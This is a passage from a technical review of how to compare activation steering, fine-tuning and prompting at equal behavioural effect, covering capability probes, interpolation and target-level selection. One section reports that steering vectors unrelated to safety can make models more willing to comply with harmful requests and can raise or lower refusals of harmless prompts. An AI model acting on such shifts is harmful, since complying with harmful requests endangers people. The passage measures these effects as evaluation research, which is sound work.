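| IFEval (following instructions) | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 0.0 | −9.5 |

Steering did the most damage to arithmetic in Llama and to factual recall in Qwen. The average changes, −2.2 and −3.3 points, don't show this difference. Testing Qwen only on MMLU would have shown no loss, although MMLU also covers factual knowledge. The steering acted on every token position, so this isn't the problem Bhandari and Wade ran into. One possible reason is that the model has to produce a fact in TriviaQA but only recognise one in MMLU.

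### Side effects on behaviour and safety

An intervention can leave every benchmark score unchanged and still alter how the model behaves towards its users. Ong and colleagues tested how steering one behaviour affects the other 66 in their set. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the judge's scores at five steering coefficients. They counted a side effect if the average slope differed clearly from zero after correcting for the large number of tests.

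Ong and colleagues found side effects in 33 to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model. A typical steering vector therefore changed 22 to 33 untargeted behaviours. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. The largest changes in that model exceeded one point on the four-point scale. These figures cover the whole usable range of coefficients, so the change between the unsteered model and a single matched setting would be smaller. They didn't test fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their counts whether it has fewer side effects.

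Scoring all 67 behaviours for every comparison may not be necessary. A single pattern, in which the model becomes more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects, so a rating of how much the model elaborates would capture a good part of them. A token count would capture much less, because length explains only a small part of the side effects. About half of the side effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, so a comparison still needs probes for any behaviour that matters in the model's intended use.

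Checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions can't replace this work, because such similarity explained at most 23% of the variation. It also can't account for effects that depend on which of the two vectors is applied. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

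Comparisons should include a separate test of safety. Li and Kasneci found that vectors for behaviours unrelated to safety, even one for shorter replies, can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. The size of the change varied with the model and the direction of steering, and in some cases the model became more cautious. Li and Kasneci could remove much of the loss of safety while keeping most of the intended effect, so at least part of the loss is avoidable.

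The model may also start refusing harmless requests. Steering Llama 3.1 in one direction with the original corrigibility vector raised its rate of refusing harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts by about 6 points, and steering in the other direction lowered it by about 6. The setting that lowered the rate also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, so one needs to test both kinds of prompt to tell whether a fall is an improvement.

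A better score on the target behaviour can hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. It reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, which the aggregate score didn't reveal.

### A minimum set of probes

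Siu and colleagues offer a model for a broad set of side-effect tests. They measure ten behaviours that they never steer, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and the tendency to prolong a conversation. Both of their reasoning tests are multiple choice, however, so they could miss the kind of loss that Raj found on GSM8K. For a comparison of steering with fine-tuning, a smaller set covers the main risks:

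| Probe | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Written arithmetic, such as 200 or more GSM8K problems | The intervention acts throughout a long answer, where small errors build up |
| Share of unfinished and unreadable answers | It separates failed generations from wrong reasoning, and the arithmetic probe already provides the data |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, such as MMLU, with a positive control | It shows whether knowledge survives when the model doesn't have to write |
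| Written factual recall, such as TriviaQA | It can fall sharply when multiple-choice scores don't |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | It detects small changes cheaply, including ones that no task in the set covers |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound suspicious | A change in refusals can be dangerous or merely annoying, and each kind of prompt reveals only one of these |
| Judged ratings of elaboration and of a few behaviours that matter for the intended use | Benchmarks with right and wrong answers don't measure how the model treats its users |

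Instruction following is the most obvious omission. Li and Kasneci's original vectors never lowered IFEval scores by more than about 2 points, so for steering it seems less urgent than the others. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could plausibly harm instruction following more, and a team that suspects this should add IFEval for both methods.

Yang and colleagues combine several side effects into one score, which makes it easier to rank methods. The separate results should appear next to any such score, because a loss of 10 points in factual recall is a serious problem for a search assistant but may not matter for a program that rewrites emails.

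## Finding the setting that produces the chosen effect

With a behavioural measure and a capability probe in hand, one can look for the strength at which each method reaches the same behavioural score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run every method at several strengths, including zero, on the same prompts. Record the behavioural score and the share of failed replies at each strength.
2. Plot the behavioural score against the strength, leaving out strengths at which many replies fail.
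3. Choose a target level E* that every method reaches, before looking at any capability scores.
4. Find each method's matched setting α*, usually by interpolating between the tested strengths on either side of E*.
5. Run the capability probe at α* and at zero. Measure the behaviour at α* as well, on prompts that played no part in finding it.
6. Subtract the capability score at α* from the score at zero.

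### Interpolation

Suppose the behavioural score is E₁ at strength α₁ and E₂ at the next tested strength α₂, and the target lies between them. A straight line between the two points gives

α* = α₁ + (α₂ − α₁) × (E* − E₁) / (E₂ − E₁)

Method B from the earlier made-up comparison has a behaviour score of 0.45 at coefficient 1 and 0.65 at coefficient 2. For a target of 0.50, linear interpolation gives α* = 1 + 1 × (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.65 − 0.45) = 1.25. Accuracy is 0.79 at coefficient 1 and 0.76 at coefficient 2, so the interpolated accuracy at 1.25 is 0.79 − 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.7825. This is 0.0175 below the unsteered accuracy of 0.80.

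The second interpolation is avoidable, because one can simply run the capability probe at 1.25. That is usually worth the extra run, since the capability curve is often not straight. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of several such curves for a simplified transformer and checked them on eleven language models. One of these curves is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token of a text. For small α it rises by about

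½ V α²

V is a variance over the plausible next tokens, and it is large if some of them are much more typical of the target concept than others. Doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the damage. At large coefficients the cross-entropy levels off, because the output hardly depends on the prompt any more.

A straight line between two measurements overstates the loss on a curve of this kind. B loses 0.01 at coefficient 1 and 0.04 at coefficient 2, which fits 0.01α² exactly. At 1.25, this formula would give a loss of 0.0156, while the straight line gives 0.0175. The error is small here, but halfway between 0 and 1 the straight line would give 0.005, twice the formula's 0.0025.

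Benchmark accuracy may not follow the same curve. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. The formula cannot predict these gains because it assumes that the model already predicts its data perfectly.

The effect curve is easier to interpolate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a language model judge whether steered replies showed the target concept, and the share judged to show it mostly followed an S-shaped curve. This curve is nearly straight in the middle, so interpolation works well there and less well near the bends.

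### How closely to space the strengths

A common approach is to start with a coarse sweep, then test more settings where they matter. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) chooses the layer with a coarse scan, then sweeps strengths more finely at that layer. It discards any setting at which the model completes less than 80% of its tasks.

A binary search needs fewer runs than an evenly spaced grid. To find a crossing between 0 and 4, it tests coefficient 2, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats the process at the new midpoint. Four runs narrow the range to a width of 0.25, which would take a grid about 16. But the search works only if the curve keeps rising across the whole range, and noise limits its precision. With 200 replies and a true rate near 0.50, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.035. B's curve rises by 0.20 per unit between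 1 and 2, so an error of that size shifts the estimated crossing by about 0.18, and halving the range much further would be unreliable.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reverse the effect match by holding the text's coherence equal and comparing how strongly it shows a personality trait. Both are scored out of 100. They use a binary search to find coefficients that give close to the target coherence, then interpolate the trait score between the coherence levels just above and below the target.

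They do this at two levels of coherence, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. One of their steering methods adds a vector at a single layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a trait score of 98.8 at a coherence of 80, while prompting scored 95.7 at its own coherence. When they matched steering to the prompt's coherence, its score fell to 74.7, so the prompted text must have been more coherent than 80. The ranking also reversed in Qwen2.5 7B, where steering scored 83.3 at a coherence of 80 and 60.9 at the prompt's level, against 71.6 for the prompt. A fixed target such as 80 is therefore fair only if every method in the comparison is measured at that coherence.

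### A shared level or a share of each method's maximum

Pharmacologists have two definitions of the dose that produces half the full effect. *Cheburator Software for Automatically Calculating Drug Inhibitory Concentrations* defines the absolute IC50 as the concentration that produces half the largest inhibition the test can show, and the relative IC50 as the concentration that produces half the largest inhibition the drug itself can achieve. If a drug never inhibits more than 60% of cell growth, its relative IC50 is the concentration that inhibits 30%.

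Comparing methods at equal effect requires a target set as an absolute behaviour score rather than as a fraction of each method's largest effect. Methods A and B both start at a score of 0.20, and in the tested range A reaches 0.60 and B reaches 0.80. At half its largest effect, A scores 0.40 and loses 0.02 of accuracy, while B scores 0.50 and loses 0.0175. The losses are almost equal, but B's behaviour score has risen 1.5 times as much as A's. When both methods score 0.50, A loses 0.04, more than twice as much as B.

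A share of the maximum also depends on the strongest setting tested. A's score was still rising at coefficient 4, so testing stronger settings would raise its maximum and move its halfway point. *Analyzing magnetic bead QuantiGene® Plex 2.0 gene expression data* prefers the absolute definition because many of its curves end before they reach their maximum.

A fraction can still be a sensible way to choose one shared level. For example, a team could hold both methods to half of the largest effect that the weaker one achieves. Bhandari and Wade similarly hold the quantized versions to a fraction of the 16-bit model's largest effect. Their comparisons between precisions are therefore at equal effect, but their comparisons between models aren't, because half of Qwen's largest effect may not equal half of Llama's.

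### Matching the level or the change

If all methods start from the same unmodified model, equal scores mean equal changes. This is no longer true when the starting scores differ, as they may for a model stored at different precisions. Suppose the 16-bit version shows a behaviour in 20% of replies and the 4-bit version in 30%. Bringing both to 50% changes the first by 30 points and the second by only 20. Matching the final scores suits someone who needs a model that shows the behaviour at a given rate. To test whether the 4-bit version can withstand a change of a given size, researchers should match the change instead, for example by bringing the 16-bit version to 50% and the 4-bit version to 60%.

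When steering and fine-tuning start from the same unmodified model, any difference between their baseline scores is noise, and matching the change from baseline would carry that noise into the target scores. For example, if the baseline is 0.23 in the steering runs and 0.17 in the fine-tuning runs, a change of 0.30 would put the two methods at 0.53 and 0.47. It's better to match the final score, or to pool the baseline measurements and use the same baseline for both methods.

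### Curves that rise and fall, and levels out of reach

An effect curve can cross the target twice. In the earlier made-up example of a judge that scores broken text as zero, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.53 and then falls to 0.40. It reaches a target of 0.45 at a coefficient of about 1.5, with a loss of 0.026, and again at about 3.6, with a loss of 0.23. The lower setting is the right one because it gives the same score with about a ninth of the loss. Yang and colleagues end each curve at its peak, which removes the second crossing.

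Even a measure that doesn't use a judge can fall while the model is still moving towards the target. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the total probability of words related to the concept keeps rising with α, but the probabilities of most individual words peak and then fall as a few others come to dominate. They saw the same pattern in real models. A measure based on one or two words could therefore fall when the behaviour doesn't, so counting many related words is safer.

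Some methods never reach the target. *Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles* reports "not reached", with no extrapolated number, when a substance doesn't reach a 50% response within the tested concentrations. By the same convention, for a target of 0.75, the entry for A would be "not reached at coefficients up to 4", along with its best score, 0.60, and the loss at that setting, 0.08.

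Stronger settings might help if the curve hasn't flattened. *Quantifying Absolute Neutralization Titers against SARS-CoV-2 by a Standardized Virus Neutralization Assay* describes blood samples whose curves flatten at a low level, so they can't reach 90% neutralisation. A's curve hadn't flattened, so the team should extend the sweep before concluding that A can't reach 0.75.

Missing entries also affect averages. If a team compares two methods on ten behaviours but averages the capability losses over only the six that both methods can change enough, it leaves out the four on which at least one method fell short. Yang and colleagues similarly omit from their plots, for clarity, methods whose concept rating peaks below 0.2 out of 2. The number of behaviours on which each method falls short should appear next to its average capability loss.

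### Choosing the level by its cost

Bhandari and Wade chose their target levels by a rule that they fixed before collecting data. For each set of runs, they take the behavioural score in the 16-bit run that lies farthest from the baseline and call it the extreme. The candidate levels lie 50%, 40% and 30% of the way from the baseline to the extreme:

E* = baseline + f × (extreme − baseline), with f = 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3

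They try levels 50%, 40% and 30% of the way from the baseline to the extreme, in that order, and accept the first at which steering the 16-bit model lowers GSM8K accuracy by less than 0.10. If no level qualifies, they drop that set of runs from the pooled results. For example, with a baseline of 0.20 and an extreme of 0.80, the candidates are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.38. If steering lowers accuracy by 0.14, 0.11 and 0.07 at these levels, they accept 0.38.

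Choosing the setting by its capability loss tends to make the reported loss small. In this example, the reported loss of 0.07 is correct for a 30% effect, but a reader who sees only that number won't learn that the loss doubles at a 50% effect. Dropping runs with large losses has a similar result. Suppose five runs have losses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.16 at every level. Their average is 0.08, but the rule keeps only the first three, which average 0.04.

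Noise adds to the problem. Suppose steering truly costs 0.10 in both the 16-bit and the 4-bit model, and each measurement is too high or too low by 0.03 with equal probability. The rule accepts the level only when the 16-bit cost comes out at 0.07. The 4-bit cost faces no such test and averages 0.10, so the 4-bit model appears to lose 0.03 more when there is no difference. (The real bias would be smaller, because both versions answer the same problems and share some of the noise.)

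Raj offers some evidence of how much selecting settings by their measured capability loss can mislead. With a capability budget of 1 point, he selected 24 nonzero settings that met the budget on one set of questions. On fresh questions, 23 still had a clear behavioural gain, but only 9 met the budget again. With budgets of 3 and 5 points, 40 of 55 and 43 of 56 settings passed both tests. Some of the failures were due to his strict lower confidence bound rather than real damage, but a setting that barely passes one capability test will often fail the next. The behavioural gains held up much better, averaging 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the fresh ones. A setting matched on behaviour alone should therefore carry over fairly well to new questions of the same kind.

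Bhandari and Wade's rule is more defensible given their question, which was whether quantization changes the capability loss from steering, not how large that loss is. The rule doesn't use the quantized models' loss, so it can't select a level because their loss happens to be low there, and the noise bias just described makes them look worse by comparison. The rule also tests the largest effect first. For sentiment, it accepted a level in all 15 of the 16-bit runs, usually 50%, so the rule probably changed little.

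When comparing steering with fine-tuning, it is fairer to set the three effect levels from the effect curves alone, and report the capability loss at each, than to exclude results where the reference method's loss exceeds 0.10. If steering were the reference, that exclusion would keep the levels and runs in which steering happened to lose little capability, without selecting for low loss in fine-tuning. A loss above 0.10 can instead prompt an inspection of the setting, since it may mean that the model is close to breaking down.

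### How the rule failed on length

In the length experiment, the extreme value came from a breakdown. Qwen's median reply grew from 203 to 258 tokens before replies began to fail, and Bhandari and Wade recorded a median of zero wherever every reply failed.

The rule defines the extreme as the score farthest from the baseline of 203 tokens. The peak of 258 is 55 tokens above the baseline, while the collapse to zero is 203 below it, so the collapse counts as the extreme. The 50% level is then 203 − 0.5 × 203, or about 102 tokens, which is half the length of the untouched model's replies. The rule was supposed to find a setting at which steering makes replies moderately longer. Halfway to the peak would have been about 230 tokens.

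On the lengthening side, the curve reaches 102 tokens only on the interpolated line between the last coefficient with surviving replies and the first at which all replies fail. Suppose the median is 300 tokens at α = 80 and zero at α = 100. Interpolation gives a matched setting of about 93, but there is no evidence that the model would write 102-token replies there.

For Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the extreme was the collapse. For Mistral, it was a peak inflated by replies that rambled almost to the token limit. Out of five 16-bit runs per model, the rule accepted a level in none for Qwen or Llama, one for Mistral and two for Gemma, so the capability-loss threshold caught most but not all of the bad matches.

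Bhandari and Wade then compared the losses on GSM8K across the 50 runs, at all three precisions, in which the curve crossed a target level. The average loss was 8.0 points where fewer than 5% of replies failed at the neighbouring coefficients, and 52.9 points where at least 30% failed at one of them. The larger loss mostly reflects the collapse of the model, so it can't show how much capability is lost by making replies longer.

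The size of the clean group is uncertain. Every 50% crossing in the 60 runs reportedly lay on the cliff, so the clean crossings presumably come from the lower levels. The correlation between failure rate and capability loss was 0.66 when calculated from the values and 0.40 from their ranks, which suggests that a few very large losses drive much of the difference.

The same error can occur with any measure that drops to zero when the text breaks down. If a model refuses 60% of risky requests, steering raises this to 85%, and a judge scores gibberish as zero, the collapse is 60 points from the baseline while the real peak is only 25 points away. Looking for the extreme only in the intended direction would fix this case and Qwen's, but not Mistral's, where the false peak was in the intended direction.

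### Leaving out the strengths that fail

Bhandari and Wade fix this by first removing every coefficient at which more than 10% of replies fail, and then finding the extreme, the levels and the crossings. They remove these coefficients only from the behavioural curve. They keep the GSM8K scores at those coefficients because unfinished answers already count as wrong there.

| Model | 16-bit runs accepted before | 16-bit runs accepted after | Average 16-bit cost after |
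|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.021 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.021 |

The matched settings also became more consistent. The standard deviation of Qwen's matched coefficient fell from 18 to 8, and to 2.1 with a stricter limit of 5% failures. With about ten prompts per coefficient, the 10% limit allows one failed reply and the 5% limit allows none. A stricter limit can also lower the strongest effect among the settings that pass, and with it the target level, so part of any reduction in capability loss may come from targeting a weaker effect.

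Llama's results show why the low capability losses in the table need careful interpretation. Its 16-bit capability loss looks no higher than Gemma's, but the average should include only runs that passed the test of losing less than 0.10. The 8-bit runs, which had no such test, had an average capability loss of 0.231. Their standard deviation was 0.327, so the gap could be partly chance, but it looks a lot like the selection effect described above. Bhandari and Wade conclude that changing Llama's reply length is unstable and causes a large capability loss.

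Bhandari and Wade ran GSM8K before the repair and, to save computing time, only at zero and within two grid steps of the original crossing. For Qwen and Gemma, the repaired crossings lie 2 to 4 grid steps from the nearest of these measurements, so estimating their capability losses requires a long interpolation. If the loss grows slowly at first and then faster, a straight line from zero overstates it, and Qwen's true loss may be even lower than 0.006. Only new measurements at the repaired settings can test that assumption about the curve. Bhandari and Wade call for these measurements and treat the capability losses for length as descriptive.

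The paper gives no figures for capability loss when replies are shortened. It reports that no model's replies could be shortened by even 30% before the model collapsed, counting an empty reply as a 100% effect. Qwen's replies became about 15% shorter before the collapse, so a milder target of half that reduction, from 203 tokens to roughly 188, was possible. A team that needs slightly shorter replies could measure the capability loss there.

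### Signs that a matched setting is unsound

Most of these problems are visible before anyone interprets the cost:

- The target level lies on the wrong side of the baseline, as 102 tokens did.
- More than 10% of replies fail at either of the tested strengths next to α*, or the failure rate jumps between them.
- The effect curve crosses the target more than once, or the target lies close to a method's highest score, where a small error in the reading moves α* a long way.
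- The behavioural score at α* misses the target by more than noise would explain when one measures it on fresh prompts.
- The nearest capability measurement is more than a grid step or two from α*.
- Repeated runs give very different matched settings, or a slightly lower target gives a much lower cost.

The first two usually mean that the level was set using strengths at which the model breaks down, and the remedy is to leave those strengths out and set the level again. For the others, it often helps to test more strengths near the crossing or to choose a target lower on the curve. If α* still varies after that, a range of capability losses is more accurate than a single figure.

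## Putting fine-tuning and prompting on the same scale as steering

Steering can be matched to a target level by varying its strength and measuring the effect, but a finished fine-tune or prompt gives only one point. The simplest solution is to use the effect at that point as the target, E*. If a system prompt brings the behaviour score to 0.60, one can set E* to 0.60, adjust the steering coefficient until steering also scores 0.60, and compare the capability scores. If both methods are fixed, such as a prompt at 0.60 and a fine-tuned model at 0.75, at least one must be tested at more settings before they can be matched. Comparing methods at several effect levels also requires testing any fixed method at more settings.

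### Three ways to get a curve from a fine-tune

| What one varies | How | What the curve describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every so many steps | The route that one training run takes |
| Training recipe | Train separate models with different learning rates or amounts of data | The end results of several complete runs |
| Size of the weight change | Multiply the finished change by a number m | Weaker and stronger versions of one finished model |

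Using checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, because one run produces all of them. Separate runs take the most compute, but each one produces a model that someone might release. Scaling needs no further training. Setting m = 0 gives the original model, m = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and m can take any other value.

The amount of training data can greatly change the effect of fine-tuning. In experiments by Yang and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, LoRA raised the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.09 with 24 labelled examples per concept and by 0.69 with 144. The two figures come from separate experiments with different prompts, but prompting scored about the same in both (1.06 and 1.03), so the data probably explains most of the gap. More data didn't always help, so a curve of effect against amount of data can dip and cross the target more than once.

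### A scaled fine-tune is not a shorter fine-tune

Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight by 1 in the first half of training and a second weight by 1 in the second half. The finished change is (1, 1). The change at the halfway checkpoint is (1, 0), while scaling the finished change by m = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5). If the behavioural effect depends on the sum of the two weight changes, it is the same in both models. But if only the change to the second weight harms arithmetic, the scaled model gets worse at arithmetic and the checkpoint does not.

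The path of real training can bend in this way. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse a simplified layer and find that early updates follow the strongest pattern in the model's errors. Once training has corrected that pattern, later updates may well point in a different direction.

A halfway checkpoint also differs from the end of a run planned to be half as long. Many recipes lower the learning rate linearly to zero, so the shorter run ends with a rate of zero, while the checkpoint is saved when the rate is still half its starting value.

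When fine-tuning changes many layers, halving the weight change does not halve the effect, so one has to measure the behaviour at each m, just as with a steering coefficient. For example, if two layers each multiply a number by 1 and fine-tuning raises both factors to 1.5, the output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 2.25, a change of 1.25. At m = 0.5, both factors are 1.25 and the output is about 1.56, a change of 0.56 instead of 0.625.

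A team should use the curve that matches how it would weaken the effect in practice. If it would stop training earlier, it should use checkpoints, and if it would scale down a finished LoRA, it should vary m. A team that reports the best of all three should likewise report the best of several options for steering, such as different layers.

### Grading a prompt

One can write a series of prompts meant to increase in strength, from "mention the Golden Gate Bridge where it fits" to "mention it in every sentence", but their effects may not follow that order. Yang and colleagues tested a tailored prompt, for which another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and a fixed prompt with the same wording every time. The fixed prompt demanded content related to the concept even if it made no sense. A judge rated concept and relevance from 0 to 2, and the table shows the changes from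 the unprompted model.

| Model | Prompt | Gain in concept rating | Loss in relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Tailored | 0.957 | 0.111 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fixed | 0.765 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tailored | 1.084 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 1.453 | 0.514 |

On the 9B model, the fixed prompt looks like a stronger version of the tailored one, with a larger effect and a larger loss of capability. On the 2B model, the fixed prompt has a smaller effect than the tailored one but still causes a larger loss. The order of the prompts therefore has to be measured on each model. Interpolation doesn't help much either, because there is no prompt 40% of the way between two wordings.

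A cruder way to weaken a prompt is to use it for only a random share of requests. If the 2B model gets the tailored prompt for half of them, its average concept gain is about 0.48 and its average relevance loss is about 0.056. Losses measured this way are an upper bound on the relevance that prompting must lose at lower concept gains, because a milder wording might lose less. This method matches only the average effect, since half of the replies show the full effect and the other half show none.

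### One formula for three interventions

Scaling by m is what lets Xu and colleagues plot fine-tuning and steering on the same axes. Most steps in a transformer multiply an activation h by a weight matrix W and may add a fixed vector b, called the bias. An intervention at such a step gives

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the changes, and m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Steering leaves W alone and uses the steering vector as Δb. LoRA leaves b alone and uses its two thin matrices, so ΔW = BA. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer can change both.

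Steering and fine-tuning differ in how the change they make to an activation depends on the input. A steering vector of (1, 0) adds (1, 0) to every activation. A weight change that adds half of the activation's first number to that number also adds (1, 0) when the activation is (2, 1), but it adds nothing when the activation is (0, 3).

Xu and colleagues varied m for steering vectors, LoRA and local weight updates in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the preference and utility log-odds from the earlier section on judge-free measures. Their weight updates changed only one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, so they are much narrower than an ordinary fine-tune.

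The curves had similar shapes for all three. The preference curve rose roughly in a straight line while m was small, then bent and levelled off. Utility peaked near m = 0, fell as m moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off. Equal values of m still don't guarantee equal effects, just as equal steering coefficients don't.

### The off-manifold account of the damage

Xu and colleagues explain the fall in utility geometrically. They assume that activations for inputs the model handles well lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible activations. The later layers learned to process activations from that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, and if it ends up far from the surface, the later layers process it unreliably.

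They describe this with a validity factor D, which is 1 near the surface and falls towards 0 away from it. For positive m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the point at which the line comes closest to the surface, and L and p set how soon and how steeply validity falls. Negative m has its own three values. The two log-odds are then

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

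α measures how directly the push points towards the behaviour. β and β′ reflect where the model started, and b and b′ are constants (not the bias above). Utility has no αm term because Xu and colleagues assume that a push towards the behaviour doesn't point towards or away from utility.

Take m₊ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, α = 0.5 and β′ = 3, with the other constants at zero.

| m | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
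|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Preference is 2.0 at both m = 5 and m = 20, but utility is four times as high at m = 5. The account thus offers a reason why two settings can produce the same preference, which makes it ambiguous which one to use when matching methods.

It also suggests that if two methods share the same p and the constants above are zero, the utility left at a given preference depends only on α²L. Doubling the length of a steering vector doubles α and divides L by four, so α²L stays the same, as it should. A method can do better only if it points more directly at the behaviour or stays closer to the surface as it moves.

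The evidence for the account is weaker than the close fits suggest. The preference formula has nine free parameters, enough to fit many smooth curves that rise, bend and flatten. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how far the activations were from any surface, so another cause of damage that grew with m could fit the data equally well. A direct test would estimate that distance for steering, LoRA and weight updates, and check whether interventions at equal distances have equal utility.

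In one stricter test, they fitted the curves on the training examples and used them to predict the test examples. For steering vectors, R² for preference was between 0.65 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases. On the AxBench concepts, it was negative for all four local weight updates, the lowest being −12.03, and for three of the four LoRA runs. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average would.

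A likely reason is that the fine-tunes had partly memorised their training texts. Most of the failures were on AxBench, which had only 64 training examples per concept, compared with 500 for the other two tasks. Separate fits to the test examples were mostly close, so the general shape held but its parameters changed. Anyone matching a fine-tune should therefore find m on prompts not used in training, because a value taken from the training examples may give a quite different effect on new ones.

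### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Adila and colleagues also start from the similarity between weight changes and activation changes, but they work out where it ends. In many current models, a feed-forward layer computes

W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

In a gated MLP layer, two matrices, W_g and W_u, expand the input. The layer applies a nonlinear function φ to one result, multiplies it elementwise (⊙) by the other, and uses a third matrix, W_d, to reduce the product to the input's original size. For small changes, steering the input h has an effect of the same form as fine-tuning W_g and W_u. Fine-tuning W_d adds a term that steering the input lacks. Steering after the layer can supply that term, and steering after the whole block can also imitate changes in attention.

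Even there, the two methods can't produce all the same functions. Each block adds its feed-forward output F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning the output weights of F changes F(x) but not x, while steering after the block changes their sum. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an F(x) that equals x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. They use "steering" to mean a trained function of the activation. The numbers below are made up to fit their example, with steering multiplying the sum by 1.5.

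| Input x | Original, x + F(x) | Fine-tuned, x + 2F(x) | Steered, 1.5 × (x + F(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Both methods can raise the first output from 4 to 6, but steering also changes the second output. Steering can move the second output from −2 to −3, although this also changes the first, while this fine-tune can't make that change at all. So neither method always has fewer side effects at equal effect. In real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, steering can sometimes change x and F(x) separately, although this may take very large coefficients.

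In practice, trained steering came close to fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained small steering adapters at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On six reasoning tasks, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. Training a single vector per layer, which is closer to the steering in the rest of this comparison, fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average.

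### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Those accuracies are all on the task each model had just learned. They show that steering can have about as large an effect as fine-tuning, but not what either method made the model forget. Measuring that requires matching the models' accuracy on the new task and then comparing their accuracy on old ones.

For example, full fine-tuning brought Llama 3.2 1B to 66.2% on ListOps, a test of nested list operations, and LoRA brought it to 60.0%. If the LoRA model then did better on old tasks, that might be only because it had changed less. A fair comparison would use a full fine-tuning checkpoint that also scored about 60% on ListOps. If that checkpoint does worse on the old tasks than the LoRA model, LoRA preserves more at equal learning.

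### Equal concept scores with different training

In a few of Xu and colleagues' results, steering and fine-tuning happen to match almost exactly. They trained each type of intervention with several objectives. Supervised training makes the example replies more probable. RePS trains the model to prefer replies that show the concept over replies that don't. SPLIT, their own objective, protects utility by making both kinds of reply more probable, and adds a penalty whenever the preference log-odds fall below a set margin. A judge rated 80 replies for each entry. The combined score is the AxBench harmonic mean.

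| Model | Intervention | Objective | Concept (0–2) | Combined (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector | SPLIT | 1.850 | 1.648 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Local weights | SPLIT | 1.850 | 1.623 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector | RePS | 1.700 | 1.555 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector | Supervised | 1.700 | 1.449 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | RePS | 1.488 | 1.401 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | Supervised | 1.488 | 1.318 |

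With the same objective and the same concept score, the steering vector and the weight update differed by 0.025, a total of two points over 80 replies. Changing the objective but not the type of intervention made a difference of 0.08 to 0.11. With so few replies, even the larger gaps could be partly noise, and neither score tests arithmetic or knowledge. Still, the training objective may matter more than whether the intervention changes weights or activations. A comparison of steering with fine-tuning that also changes the objective can't separate the two effects.

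### SteerScope

SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' evaluation suite, is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Eight steering methods take their direction from activation statistics or sparse-autoencoder features, nine train the intervention for each concept, and two use a separate network to produce an intervention from a description. The other four methods are the tailored prompt, the fixed prompt, LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning.

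There are 15 metrics. One is the concept rating, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency, which a judge rates
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy competition mathematics (MATH) and instruction following (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two scores for social bias (BBQ)
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones (JailbreakBench)

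The last three describe the method itself. They measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much it depends on which examples are in that data.

Yang and colleagues divide each side effect by the range of its scale, then average the eleven results with equal weight to get a composite loss. A composite loss of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by a tenth of their range on average. A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token steering that acts at every layer, raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

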